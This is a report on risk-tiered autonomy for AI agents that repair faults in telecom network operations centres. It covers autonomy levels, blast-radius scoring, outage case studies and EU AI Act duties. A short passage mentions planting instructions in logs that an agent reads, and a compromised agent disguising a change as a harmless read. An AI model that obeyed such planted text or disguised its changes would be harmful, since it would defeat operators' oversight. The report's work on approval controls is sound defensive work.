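# Risk-tiered autonomy for automated incident resolution in telecom network operations centres

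## How a network operations centre handles an incident, and what an AI agent can take over

A network operations centre (NOC) is the team, with its systems, that monitors a telecom network, handles its faults and restores service. An incident is a fault or degradation, usually grouped from many alarms, that the centre tracks in a ticket until someone closes it. Engineers used to close these tickets, but telecom operators now also run AI agents, which are software built on a language model that chooses and calls tools to investigate or change the network. Some of these agents can carry out a repair and close the ticket themselves. Risk-tiered autonomy is a way of deciding when to let them do so. The operator sorts incidents by how much harm a wrong repair could do, lets the agent resolve the low-risk ones alone, and has it pass the rest to an engineer with a diagnosis and, in most cases, a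 proposed repair.

### One fault, from alarm to closure

A radio cell, one of the coverage areas that a mobile mast serves, might stop carrying traffic at two in the morning. The equipment may raise an alarm. If its self-tests still pass even though no phone can connect, it may raise none, and the cell's only sign of failure is a traffic counter that has dropped to zero. Neighbouring cells pick up the displaced phones and may raise load alarms. If the fault is in the link that connects the mast to the rest of the network, every other cell on that link is affected too.

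The first step is to filter the alarms. Software drops the redundant ones, groups the rest into one incident and opens a ticket with the place, time, affected service and priority. Filtering is a separate step in ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), the European edition of TS 28.100, a specification from 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards.

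Diagnosis comes next. A person or an automated system has to recognise that there is a real fault, then work out its type and which piece of equipment it affects (3GPP calls this demarcation), then find the cause. A cell can go silent because of a hung software process, a broken radio unit, a cut fibre, a dead power supply, or a bad setting entered the evening before. Several of these look alike to someone diagnosing the fault remotely.

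The repair may be a remote command. ETSI lists resetting hardware or software, switching to backup hardware and reverting to the backup software. If none of these works, a technician drives to the mast. The NOC then checks that phones connect and that traffic has returned to normal for that cell at that hour. The traffic check is difficult at two in the morning, when normal traffic may be close to zero. The NOC should close the ticket only after these checks. A false closure, where the fault persists or the repair has caused another, is worse than an open ticket because people stop looking for the fault.

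Operators usually split this work among three lines of staff. First-line staff watch the alarms around the clock, check tickets, follow written procedures such as a remote reset, and call out field technicians. Second-line engineers specialise in one part of the network, such as radio or transport, and handle faults that the procedures did not fix. They read logs, trace causes and plan changes. Third-line engineers, often working with the equipment maker, deal with software defects, design errors and recurring faults. For the silent cell, the first line would try the reset, the second line would find that a process had hung, and the third line would investigate why it hangs on this software version. The division between lines varies by operator, and 3GPP divides the work by task without specifying which line does each one.

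### Scripts, assistants and agents

Software can take part in this work in three different ways. The first is a script, which runs fixed steps. For example, if a cell has carried no traffic for twenty minutes and its link is up, the script resets the radio unit, waits, runs a test, and pages an engineer if nothing has changed. An engineer can read the script beforehand and know everything it will do.

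An assistant built on a language model reads the alarms, logs and old tickets and recommends a repair, but an engineer must enter the command. An agent has the tools to make the repair itself. For example, it might query the counters, check the link, find a change from the previous night in the change log, and then revert that change or reset the unit, all without following a prewritten sequence.

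An assistant and an agent differ mostly in their credentials. The same model can sit behind both, and an assistant becomes an agent when an administrator gives its account write access. Scripts can also act without approval, but an agent is new in that it both chooses its own steps and can change the network. An operator therefore cannot learn the worst action it could take by reading a program, and has to check what the agent's account permits.

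Webb and Bushaus (2024), in *Autonomous networks*, a report for the industry association TM Forum, similarly distinguish automation, which relies on predefined rules, from autonomy, in which systems make independent decisions. This distinction matters when reading adoption figures. About 32% of operators have introduced basic generative AI into network operations, according to a March 2026 TM Forum report summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, but this figure does not show how many agents have write access.

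### Severity and action risk

Severity is how much harm an incident is already doing, and it largely determines the ticket's priority. Action risk is how much harm the proposed repair could do if it is wrong. The two are easy to confuse, so here are two invented cases in which one is high and the other is low.

At six in the evening, a software process hangs and 40 cells go down. About 30,000 customers lose service, and the ticket gets the highest priority. The proposed repair is to restart the process, which would interrupt no traffic because the cells are already down. If the diagnosis is wrong, the cells stay down and the operator has lost three minutes.

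Elsewhere, a router that collects the traffic of 300 masts logs occasional errors on one of its two uplinks. The other uplink carries all the traffic, no customer notices, and the ticket gets the lowest priority. The proposed repair changes the router's routing configuration. One wrong line could cut off all 300 masts, and possibly the management connection an engineer would need to restore the earlier state (a rollback).

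An incident's severity is a poor guide to what the agent should be allowed to do, though it still matters because it determines how much harm a delay does. An operator that let its agent handle only low-priority tickets would make the wrong choice in both cases. The 30,000 customers would wait for an engineer to approve a restart, and the agent would be free to edit the router.

The restart is harmless, though, only if all 40 cells are actually silent. If five still work, it cuts off their customers. Action risk therefore depends on both the action and the state of the network, and has to include the blast radius, meaning the devices, services and customers that a wrong action could affect.

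### Levels 0 to 5

TM Forum maintains an industry scale for autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5 and scores five tasks (Telecoms Tech News, 2026): awareness (noticing what happens in the network), analysis (finding the cause), decision (choosing a response), execution (carrying it out) and intent (setting the goal that the other four serve, such as "restore failed cells within fifteen minutes"). 3GPP grades networks by the same five tasks. The division of labour below comes from ETSI, with TM Forum's names for the levels.

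| Level | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Execution | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Shared | People | People | Shared | People |
| 2, partial | Shared | Shared | People | System | People |
| 3, conditional | System | Shared | Shared | System | People |
| 4, highly autonomous | System | System | System | System | Shared |
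| 5, fully autonomous | System | System | System | System | System |

The system takes over execution before it takes over decisions. At Level 2, software already makes every change, but only after a person has chosen it. Levels 2 to 4 matter most for unreviewed repair because that is where decision-making passes from people to the system. Webb and Bushaus describe Level 3 as machines that assist people and still rely on their oversight, and Level 4 as truly autonomous decision-making. 3GPP gives the system somewhat more autonomy at Level 3, where it can already run the whole loop from detection to repair under rules that people have written.

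For fault management 3GPP splits the five tasks into eleven, lettered A to K. The latest edition in 3GPP's *Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2020), the specification's version history as it stood in April 2025, is Release 18, which arose in April 2024 by automatic upgrade. That probably explains why its lettering errors are the same as those of Release 17, which 3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level* reproduces. At Level 2 the execution of the repair bears the letter J, although J is the decision and K is execution, and J then appears again among the tasks left to people. At Level 3 the letters for working out recovery options and for choosing one are each a place too early. The names of the tasks are clear enough, and going by them gives this:

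| Fault-management task | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect fault data (C) | System, by set rules | System | System |
| Filter alarms (D) | System, by set rules | System | System |
| Recognise the fault (E) | System, by set rules | System | System |
| Predict faults (F) | People | System, for certain faults, by set rules | System |
| Find type and affected equipment (G) | System, by set rules | System | System |
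| Find the root cause (H) | People | System, by set rules | System |
| Work out recovery options (I) | People | System, for certain faults, by set rules | System |
| Choose the action (J) | People | System, for certain faults, by set rules | System |
| Execute the action (K) | System | System | System |
| Turn goals into rules (A) | People | People | System, in certain scenarios, by set rules |
| Check results against goals (B) | People | People | System, in certain scenarios, by set rules |

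"Set rules" here means what 3GPP calls control information, the rules or policies that people specify in advance. For the silent cell, a Level 2 system would report which radio unit has failed, then wait for an engineer to find the hung process and choose the restart, which the system would run. At Level 3 the system could do all of this itself, provided the operator had included hung processes among the "certain faults". At Level 4 it would no longer need a rule for each step.

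### What a level does not settle

3GPP does not list the "certain faults", so the operator has to choose them. That list is most of what an operator needs to know before it switches an agent on.

The eleven tasks also leave out closure. They end with execution, and none is to check that traffic has returned to the affected cell or to close its ticket. The closest are clearing alarms, which 3GPP lists under "other corresponding actions", and task B, which compares results with a goal such as a target response time. The grading excludes physical repairs, so a network can score Level 4 in fault management and still send technicians out every night. ETSI does include a rule that a decision reviewed by a human prevails over one generated by the system, at every level, but the rule doesn't require anyone to review decisions.

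The larger gap arises because TM Forum assigns each level to a scenario, which is one operation flow in one network domain, such as fault management in the radio network. Telecoms Tech News points out that TM Forum's taxonomy lists the applicability of Level 4 as "select scenarios". nbn's Australian validation, for example, covers a single service on fixed wireless. People also remain part of the design. TM Forum's standard package for fault management, *IG1501 AN L4 Fault Management Solution Package v1.0.0* (2025), includes the involvement of operational staff and repair guidance in natural language.

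A shift leader cannot tell from an operator's Level 4 score for radio fault management which of today's radio incidents the agent may close without human review. Fierce Network reports that some operators think they could resolve 95% of trouble tickets without human intervention, given enough automation. They may be right, but the estimate does not identify which tickets. Operators also seem to keep people involved in handling exceptions. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News.

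### Where the industry stands

Published figures on autonomy levels differ widely. TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies for its March 2026 report, and 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier (*How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*).

*Navigating autonomous networks*, a 2025 report by the IBM Institute for Business Value and TM Forum, surveyed 200 executives in six countries, who classified their own organisations by autonomy level. The weighted average was 1.9. Level 0 or 1 was chosen by 38%, Level 2 by 35%, Level 3 by 22% and Level 4 by 6% (the total is 101% because of rounding).

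Accenture was far more pessimistic, placing roughly 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1 after surveying "a few hundred" telecom executives, according to Fierce Network's *Accenture*.

These results cannot all describe the same set of companies. Accenture's 79% at the bottom of the scale and TM Forum's 21% at Level 3 or above add up to 100%, which leaves nobody at Level 2, the most common answer in IBM's survey. Some of the difference must come from who answered. TM Forum had more respondents than companies, so some companies count more than once, and people who fill in a TM Forum survey probably work where the scale already has supporters. Accenture describes its sample too loosely for anyone to compare it with the others. In IBM's survey, at least, the executives graded themselves, and an executive who has to rate a whole network with one number can reasonably base it on the best domain, the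 worst or something in between.

The question a survey asks affects the result even more than the sample does. Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reports that 20% of surveyed operators claim Level 4 or 5 in select domains, which is compatible with a low level overall. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence* reports a finding by the research arm of the mobile operators' association that more than two thirds of operators have not got beyond Level 2.

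TM Forum's Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Tool (ANLET) scores single scenarios. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* pooled the results of 45 telcos that had assessed themselves with it since 2024. The average score for tested scenarios reached 3.7 in 2025, but Bain places most telcos at Level 1 to 2 across their whole networks. Operators choose which scenarios to test, and Bain notes that the leaders start with the easier ones.

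Bain's average scores are 2.7 for fault management and 1.9 for change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and configuration. Telcos have the most difficulty with change management. Many repairs are configuration changes, so an agent that diagnoses well may still have to act through the least automated part of the operation.

The number of scenarios at a full 4.0 is presumably smaller than the number of validations, in which TM Forum confirms an operator's score. TM Forum presented 37 certificates in November 2025 and by June 2026 reported 40 validations for 17 operators. Telecoms Tech News treats these as scenarios that have reached Level 4, but Bain lists validated scores of 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8 among the public results.

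According to Fierce Network, TM Forum's own 2026 report describes the ANLET instrument as excessively subjective and high-level, and the association is working on improvements. Operators were already having trouble with grading in 2024. In a survey that year by Webb and Bushaus, with 111 respondents at 82 companies, 24% called level evaluation a serious challenge and another 58% called it somewhat of a challenge. The scores are good enough to show that a few scenarios have reached much higher levels of autonomy than the rest of their networks, but they are too coarse to justify letting an agent close a ticket.

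### A working scale of four tiers

That permission needs a separate scale that applies to a class of incident together with its proposed repair. The four risk tiers below are a working scale, separate from the TM Forum and 3GPP levels. They are numbered in the opposite direction from those levels, so Tier 1 gives the agent the most freedom.

| Tier | Who decides on the repair | Who carries it out | Who closes the ticket |
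|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Agent | Agent; engineers check a sample afterwards |
| 2 | Agent | Agent | Engineer, after reviewing the repair |
| 3 | Engineer, on the agent's proposal | Agent, once the engineer approves | Engineer |
| 4 | Engineer, on the agent's evidence and diagnosis | Engineer | Engineer |

The silent cell could fall into any of these tiers, and a single Level 4 scenario can contain all of them. Restarting a hung process on a cell with no traffic is a plausible Tier 1 repair. Reverting last night's setting on that one cell might be Tier 2, since the change may have had a purpose that the agent cannot see. If the repair touches a link that other masts share, Tier 3 seems right, and the agent gives the engineer a recommendation with the diagnosis, proposed repair, evidence, risk and rollback plan. If the evidence points to several causes at once, the case is Tier 4, and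 the agent should hand over what it has found and leave the network unchanged.

A class can later move to a tier with more autonomy, which is called promotion. Michael Hanson of Verizon described something similar to the IBM Institute for Business Value. He said that people stay in the loop for decisions that "aren't yet deterministic", but once telemetry proves that an action consistently has the right outcome, Verizon lets it run in a closed loop with monitoring. He did not give a number for "consistently" in that remark.

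## Sorting incidents and repairs into risk tiers

An operator first has to decide what to sort into the four tiers. Ticket priority is unsuitable because it mostly follows severity. The action alone is also insufficient, because the risk of a restart depends on whether the cell is still serving anyone.

A risk tier applies to a combination of the class of incident, the proposed action, the equipment it would act on (the target), and the circumstances at that moment. For example, restarting a cell's radio unit when the cell has carried no traffic for twenty minutes and nobody is working on the mast has a tier, but restarting in general does not. The tier may change if any part of that description changes.

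Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for teams that run agents on GitHub, treats software changes the same way. Risk depends on where a change is made, how easily it can be reversed and how quickly it reaches users. An edit to a file that controls every later release can be as small as an edit to a help file. Microsoft calls the dangerous places "small diff, big consequence" areas. A telecom equivalent is one line of routing policy on a core router.

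In practice, the sorting has to happen twice. Engineers assign a tier to each recurring combination of incident and repair in advance, and software checks the circumstances just before the agent acts. The second check should only be able to increase human involvement.

A system other than the agent should rate the risk. Microsoft's sample code reads the risk level from the agent's own plan, which is convenient, but an agent that has misunderstood the fault will probably misjudge the risk too. Ravi Kant Sharma of the equipment maker Ericsson avoids this in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026). The management system looks up the type of action in its own model of the network, so that a compromised agent cannot pass off a change as a harmless read.

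### What to measure

A repair's blast radius is the number of devices, services and customers that depend on its target, according to the network inventory. The useful count includes only customers who have service now and could lose it. If 40 cells are already down, restarting the process behind them therefore has a blast radius near zero, however many people are already without service.

Spare capacity is the capacity left on other equipment if the target goes out of service. The agent's software can calculate it from live load counters and the standby equipment's rated capacity.

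Sharma scores reversibility as immediate, delayed or irreversible, but it is hard to measure. Customers care about how long it takes until their phones work again, which can be hours longer than the time it takes to undo the command. Reversal also requires a working management connection, which the change may have broken.

Service criticality ranks what the target carries. In Sharma's ranking simple sensors come lowest, then ordinary mobile broadband, then services that need very short delays, and emergency services at the top. If a target carries several of these, the highest counts. (The law protects emergency calls as well, whatever the operator's own ranking.)

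Operators can start measuring novelty by counting how often their old tickets show the same fault, with the same repair, on the same type of equipment. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), Arun Malik of Microsoft's cloud network adds statistical tests for incidents that depart from known patterns, and sends those incidents to people. Novelty is separate from the agent's confidence in its diagnosis, because an agent can be very confident about a fault unlike any it has encountered.

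Time of day affects risk mostly through the other factors, because it changes how many customers a cell is serving and how much spare capacity the standby has.

The change calendar and the log of recent agent actions show whether other work is under way. Sharma's software checks that log for three patterns in which each action might look fine by itself: one agent repeatedly adjusting the same setting, a setting going back and forth, and several agents acting on the same equipment within a short time.

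Signs of an attack include unfamiliar logins, settings that changed without a change ticket, and unrelated devices failing together. When these signs are present, a repair could destroy evidence. An attacker may also have planted instructions in the log the agent reads, and systems built on language models are known to be vulnerable to this. An article by a TM Forum member lists security-sensitive tasks among the actions for which telecom operators require approval, along with major network changes, high-impact customer decisions and novel scenarios.

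### Calculating a blast radius

Before any repair, Malik's system checks which services and customers the action could affect, whether there is enough redundancy to absorb the loss, and whether other operations could make things worse. It sends any action whose risk is above a set threshold to a person. The following example shows how this might work at the invented operator with 20,000 incidents a month.

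In this example, which uses invented figures, link A connects 10 masts to the rest of the network and keeps dropping packets. The agent proposes moving link A's traffic to link B, which can carry 8 Gbit/s and already serves 8 other masts. Each mast has three cells, and each cell has about 750 customers.

The topology check starts from the equipment that the action touches and follows every dependency downstream. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) similarly defines blast radius for AI agents in banks that rely on each other's output as everything downstream of the point of failure in a dependency graph. In the paper's simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the 6 agents downstream and left the other 10 running.

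The agent's proposal for the link touches both A and B. A has 10 masts, 30 cells and 22,500 customers downstream, and B has 8 masts, 24 cells and 18,000 customers, for a total of 40,500 customers. The move could hurt everyone on B, who are easy to leave out of the count.

The redundancy check then reduces that number, or fails to. It compares the combined traffic with the 8 Gbit/s that B can carry.

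| Time | Traffic on A | Traffic on B | Load on B after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 0.5 Gbit/s | 0.3 Gbit/s | 10% |
| 14:00 | 2.9 Gbit/s | 2.3 Gbit/s | 65% |
| 20:00 | 5.2 Gbit/s | 4.4 Gbit/s | 120% |

At 14:00, B has spare capacity, so its own customers are safe. If the move fails, the blast radius is the 22,500 customers on A, who lose service until the agent switches back. At 20:00, the same command would overload B and degrade service for all 40,500 customers.

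Although 03:00 looks like the best time to act on these figures, the software should block the move if the change calendar shows a technician replacing a card in the router at the end of B that night. The move would put all 18 masts on a link that the technician is about to unplug, so the blast radius would be 40,500 again.

The count of affected customers can be no more accurate than the inventory. If a cable or a software dependency is missing from the graph, its customers are missing from the count. Malik reports that no autonomous action exceeded its predicted blast radius. This is encouraging, but the result is self-reported, comes from a cloud network and doesn't include the number of actions. A telecom operator with equipment from decades of mergers probably has a worse inventory.

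### Adding the factors up, or letting the worst one decide

Once each factor has a value, Sharma combines the values into one tier with a weighted score. Six factors get points, two of them count one and a half times, and the maximum is 21. A total of 0 to 4 is Low, 5 to 8 is Medium, 9 to 12 is High, and anything above 12 is Critical. Each higher tier requires a stricter check before the action runs. A Low action is only logged, a Medium one has to stay within set bounds, and a High one needs the agreement of an independent validator.

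Sharma opens with the case of an energy-saving agent that finds a cell without traffic and decides to switch it off, although the cell is the only one providing emergency coverage in its area. The table below uses Sharma's published definitions to score that case and two repairs at the invented operator. Assigning points sometimes required judgement, and the table shows them after weighting.

| Factor (weight) | Switch off the only emergency cell | Restart a silent cell | Change routing policy on one core router |
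|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the target (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action (1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Service criticality (1.5) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent's autonomy (1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repetition pattern (1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Band | High | High | Medium |

The emergency cell has the highest possible value for service criticality but still falls below the Critical band, because it is a single cell and an operator can switch it back on immediately. If the reversal counted as delayed, the total would be 13 and the case would be Critical. A single point for reversibility therefore determines whether a region's emergency coverage gets the strictest check. Sharma intends the top band to require several high values at once, so no factor can reach it alone; the heaviest contributes 6 points.

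The other two columns are worse. Restarting a cell that serves nobody scores 9 because the score doesn't account for targets that are already out of service. Changing the routing policy of a core router scores only 7 because the router counts as one element and, in a network that isn't divided into separate virtual networks for different services, criticality defaults to ordinary broadband. The router change would face only a bounds check, which it passes automatically if nobody has defined bounds for that setting. An operator could count everything downstream as the scope, but that would raise the router change to 10, only one point above the cell restart.

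Sharma's weights and thresholds are adjustable, and operators can add hard constraints, such as never switching off the last cell with emergency coverage. A constraint like that would stop the energy-saving agent, but it works because it applies regardless of the weighted sum.

The alternative is to set the tier by the worst factor. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate agents on twelve dimensions from 1 (Low) to 3 (High), and a single 3 puts the agent in the top risk tier. They adopted this rule so that averaging would not hide a high risk. They also calculate an average to separate Medium from Low, but by their definitions it never changes the result, because an agent rated 1 on every dimension averages 1, and any 2 already makes the agent at least Medium.

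Their scales don't transfer directly to a NOC. They rate a whole agent once, and anything public-facing counts as High for blast radius, which would put nearly every repair in a phone network in the top tier. They also rate full autonomy as High, just as Sharma gives points for it. That makes sense for judging an existing agent, but it's circular when the operator uses the rating to decide how much autonomy to grant, so autonomy has to be left out of the factors for sorting repairs.

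A worst-factor rule ignores accumulated risk, so a repair with one moderate risk gets the same tier as a repair with five. Adding up the factors handles this better, although Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a long list of minor items (in their case, the tools an agent has) can dominate the total. It seems sensible to let the worst factor set the tier and add a simple rule for accumulation. The invented operator counts three Tier 2 factors as one Tier 3 factor.

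### Standard changes and Omantel's tiers

IT service management has long had a simpler method, the standard change. This is a routine, low-risk change with a documented procedure that managers approve once, in advance. Standard changes might include replacing a failed disk in a server. Staff can carry them out as often as needed without asking again, while other changes each need their own assessment. Microsoft's training unit has a similar approach for agents, which may run "pre-approved workflows" within defined limits.

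Much of Tier 1 can start from an operator's existing list of standard changes, which is probably quicker than scoring everything from scratch, but the list needs two adjustments. First, the approval has to specify which commands the agent may use and on which targets, because an agent chooses its steps, while a standard change has fixed steps that the approval already covers. Second, the agent needs explicit checks for circumstances that a person carrying out the change would usually notice, such as a colleague already working in the same cabinet. A worst-factor rule supplies these checks for each case, which a list approved in advance can't do.

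In *Telecoms operators need a governance-first approach to AgenticOps*, Sukrit Kalia of the Omani operator Omantel proposes a tier model specifically for telecom agents that ties an agent's autonomy to the blast radius of its actions. The agent only advises on high-risk changes to the core network, but has full autonomy over low-risk, reversible functions such as load balancing. People can override the agent at every tier, and a software layer between the agents and the live network enforces the policy before an action goes through.

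The two ends of Kalia's model correspond roughly to Tier 4 and Tier 1. The emphasis on blast radius seems right, since it differs more between repairs than any other factor. But a function is too broad a unit to assign to a tier. The agent was load balancing when it moved traffic from link A to link B, which was reasonable at 14:00 but a bad idea at 20:00.

### Five classes at the invented operator

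The invented operator uses a worst-factor rule to assign tiers. Each row below gives the limits for one factor, and a repair gets the highest tier number that any row produces. A real operator would set its own limits.

| Factor | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with service who could lose it | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 25,000 | Over 25,000 | Cannot be calculated |
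| Spare capacity | Enough at the busiest hour, or none needed | Enough for now | Not enough | Unknown |
| Return of service after an undo | Within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Longer, or needs a site visit | Impossible |
| Services at risk | Ordinary | Business lines with guarantees | Emergency calls in some area | Emergency-call routing itself |
| Same fault, repair and equipment in the past year | Over 100 times | 20 to 100 times | Under 20 times | Fault matches no known pattern |
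| Other work on the target or its standby | None | | Yes | |
| Signs of an attack | None | | | Any |

**Restarting a stalled cell** is a familiar repair that comes up 4,000 times a month. The cell carries no traffic, so restarting it cuts nobody off and loses no emergency coverage. Every row gives Tier 1. The software still has to confirm that no working cell shares the same radio unit. It also has to detect if 200 cells stall within an hour. In that case, something they have in common has probably failed, and restarting them all might make it worse, so they shouldn't be treated as separate Tier 1 incidents.

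**Restarting one instance of core software** comes up 600 times. The core runs this software as ten instances that share the load, each at 60% of its capacity and serving 20,000 customers. If one restarts, the other nine have enough spare capacity, rising to about 67%. But the 20,000 customers on the restarted instance have to register again on another, and some will lose a call. The repair is therefore Tier 2 for both customers and the return of service. The operator also lets only one instance restart at a time, because two agents could otherwise restart different instances at once while both following the rules.

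**Moving traffic off an unstable backhaul link**, as in the case of links A and B, comes up 900 times. It is Tier 2 because 22,500 customers are exposed and the standby has enough capacity for now. In the silent cell case, a repair to a shared link looked like Tier 3, but the tier is lower here because the software can measure the standby's capacity before moving traffic. If that check fails, as it would at 20:00, the incident goes to Tier 3 and an engineer decides.

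**Changing the routing policy on a core router** comes up 25 times a month. Far more than 25,000 customers depend on the router, emergency calls cross it, and a mistake could cut the management connection and require a site visit. Under the table, each of these puts the change in Tier 3. Kalia would have the agent only advise on high-risk core changes, which apparently means going further than Tier 3 and leaving the execution to the engineer. There is a good case for that, and it would add little work at 25 incidents a month.

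**An emergency-call routing fault** causes calls to emergency services to fail or reach the wrong control room. The repair would change how those calls are routed, which makes it Tier 4.

| Class | Incidents a month | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a stalled cell | 4,000 | 1 |
| Restart one core software instance with spares | 600 | 2 |
| Move traffic off an unstable backhaul link | 900 | 2 |
| Change routing policy on a core router | 25 | 3 |
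| Emergency-call routing fault | 2 | 4 |

The five classes cover 5,527 of the operator's 20,000 monthly incidents. The remaining 14,473 stay at Tier 4 until somebody sorts them. Nearly three quarters of the sorted incidents belong to one class, which is also the easiest to classify.

### Rogers, July 2022

Two large outages can serve as a test of these factors because investigators published what went wrong in unusual detail. However, in both cases employees made planned network changes rather than incident repairs, and no AI agent was involved.

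On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade of its core network. At 4:43 a.m., its staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect customers' access networks to the core. The filter had limited how much routing information these routers passed on. Without it, these routers flooded the core routers with routing information, and the core routers began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost mobile and fixed service, and many could not reach emergency services. Service returned gradually over about a day.

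Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, confirms that the risk rating had fallen. Rogers rated the first change in the series "High", later ones "Medium" and the one that caused the outage "Low". Its algorithm counted earlier successes when assessing risk, and the earlier phases had gone well. Because of the low rating, the change did not require additional scrutiny, higher approval or a laboratory test.

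This was a mistake, because the earlier successes involved different changes. Even if they had made an error in the sixth phase less likely, they would not have reduced the damage it could do. A good record can be a reason to promote a class of repair, but it shouldn't lower the value of any factor in the table except novelty.

Under the invented operator's limits, the Rogers change would have been at least Tier 3. The number of customers alone would put it there, and so would the other changes Rogers had made in the same maintenance window. Those changes made it hard to know which one to undo, and staff first worked on rolling back the wrong one. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Remote staff had also lost the management network, which ran over the failed core, so people had to travel to the routers. In Sharma's scheme, with default weights and several routers as the target, the change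 would score 8, which is Medium.

But the result depends on what the graph includes. A calculation that followed only customer traffic would have counted just the customers downstream of the distribution routers, whereas the damage spread into the core through the exchange of routing information. For a routing change, the graph therefore has to include every router that accepts routes from the target. It should also record whether those routers limit how many routes they accept, which Rogers' core routers did not.

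Signs of an attack would have been less helpful, because a network-wide failure can look much the same whether an attack or maintenance caused it. At 6:00, Rogers' chief technology officer was warning his counterparts at Bell and TELUS about possible cyberattacks, although Rogers' own maintenance had caused the failure.

Rogers has since replaced its algorithm. Xona Partners found that the new one would have rated the change "High" because of its type, but they also call it complex and say that its quality can only be judged in use. The same caution applies to the limits above. After an outage, it is easy to find a factor that would have flagged the change that caused it, and we can't tell from one outage how many harmless changes the same limits would have sent to an engineer.

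### AT&T Mobility, February 2024

The outage at AT&T Mobility, an American operator, is a better test of reversibility. At 2:42 on the morning of 22 February 2024, an employee put a misconfigured piece of equipment into the live network to add capacity. Downstream equipment passed the error on, and three minutes later the network went into a protective mode that disconnected every device. The FCC, the American communications regulator, found that the outage affected more than 125 million devices, blocked 92 million voice calls, and kept over 25,000 calls from reaching an emergency call centre (*February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*, 2024).

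Undoing the change took close to two hours, but restoring full service took at least twelve. As soon as the network came back, all the disconnected phones tried to register at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. Engineers cut off access to overloaded systems and rebooted others. According to the FCC, clearing the congestion and related problems took more than 10 hours after the network was restored. Some emergency calls were still failing that afternoon.

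So reversing the setting could not undo its effects. Malik requires every action to be reversible and has the system save each device's configuration before changing it. This is good practice, but restoring a saved configuration would have returned AT&T's network to its earlier state without registering any phones. The invented operator therefore measures the return of service. It also places restarting a core software instance in Tier 2, even though a restart is one of the simplest repairs, because it makes 20,000 customers register again, as happened on a far larger scale at AT&T.

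Both operators made their changes at night, when few people would notice a short interruption, but both outages ran through the following day. A blast radius calculated from traffic at 3 a.m. is only valid if the operator can recover before traffic rises in the morning. If a failed repair would take long to recover from, the calculation should use traffic from the busiest hour that the outage could reach.

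A topology check would have missed the risk here because new equipment has no customers downstream, so the calculation would have given a blast radius of zero for a change that disconnected everyone. An operator would have had to flag the change for its novelty, or have a flat rule that anything new in the core goes to an engineer. In a notice after the outage, the FCC stressed that new platforms, software updates and configuration changes in live networks need careful preparation to avoid unintended consequences.

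AT&T's procedures already required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody reviewed it, and a second employee loaded the change anyway. The FCC concluded that it should not be possible to load a change that has not met the requirements. AT&T's procedures now prevent maintenance work from starting until someone confirms the review. Risk tiers should be enforced in the same way, so that an agent's account cannot run a Tier 3 repair until an engineer approves it.

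## Legal duties that limit what an agent may decide, and who is liable

A legal duty can determine a repair's tier before anyone calculates its blast radius, but few duties do so directly. Most laws that apply to telecom operators require them to keep a record, meet a deadline or achieve a result, such as connecting an emergency call, and let them choose whether a person or an agent makes the repair. The clearest exception is a British rule that requires two people to agree on certain changes.

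### The EU AI Act and its new timetable

The heaviest duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A NOC agent that met this description would have to satisfy the Act's requirements on human oversight, logging and risk management. For other agents, the Act requires little beyond steps to help staff understand AI.

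The Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. The new date is in Article 113(c) of the official text of the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators chose a fixed date instead of tying it to the publication of technical standards, so companies should not plan on another extension. Only one of those standards had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

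An agent already in service on that date is exempt from these duties under Article 111 until its design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long, because operators replace the language model behind an agent, give the agent new tools and allow it to carry out new classes of repair. Article 111 does not settle whether any of these is a significant change.

### Whether a NOC agent is a safety component

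Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The Omnibus also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and the like. Paragraph 1b reverses that exclusion if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

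Most of the case against high-risk status comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The Commission's test is whether the AI system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to injury or physical damage to property. Its example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. The Commission places trouble-ticket management, network optimisation and load prediction outside the category. A NOC agent restores service; it doesn't protect a mast from fire or collapse. Recital 55, the Act's explanatory note on critical infrastructure, also describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, which fits a fire alarm much better than software that runs the network.

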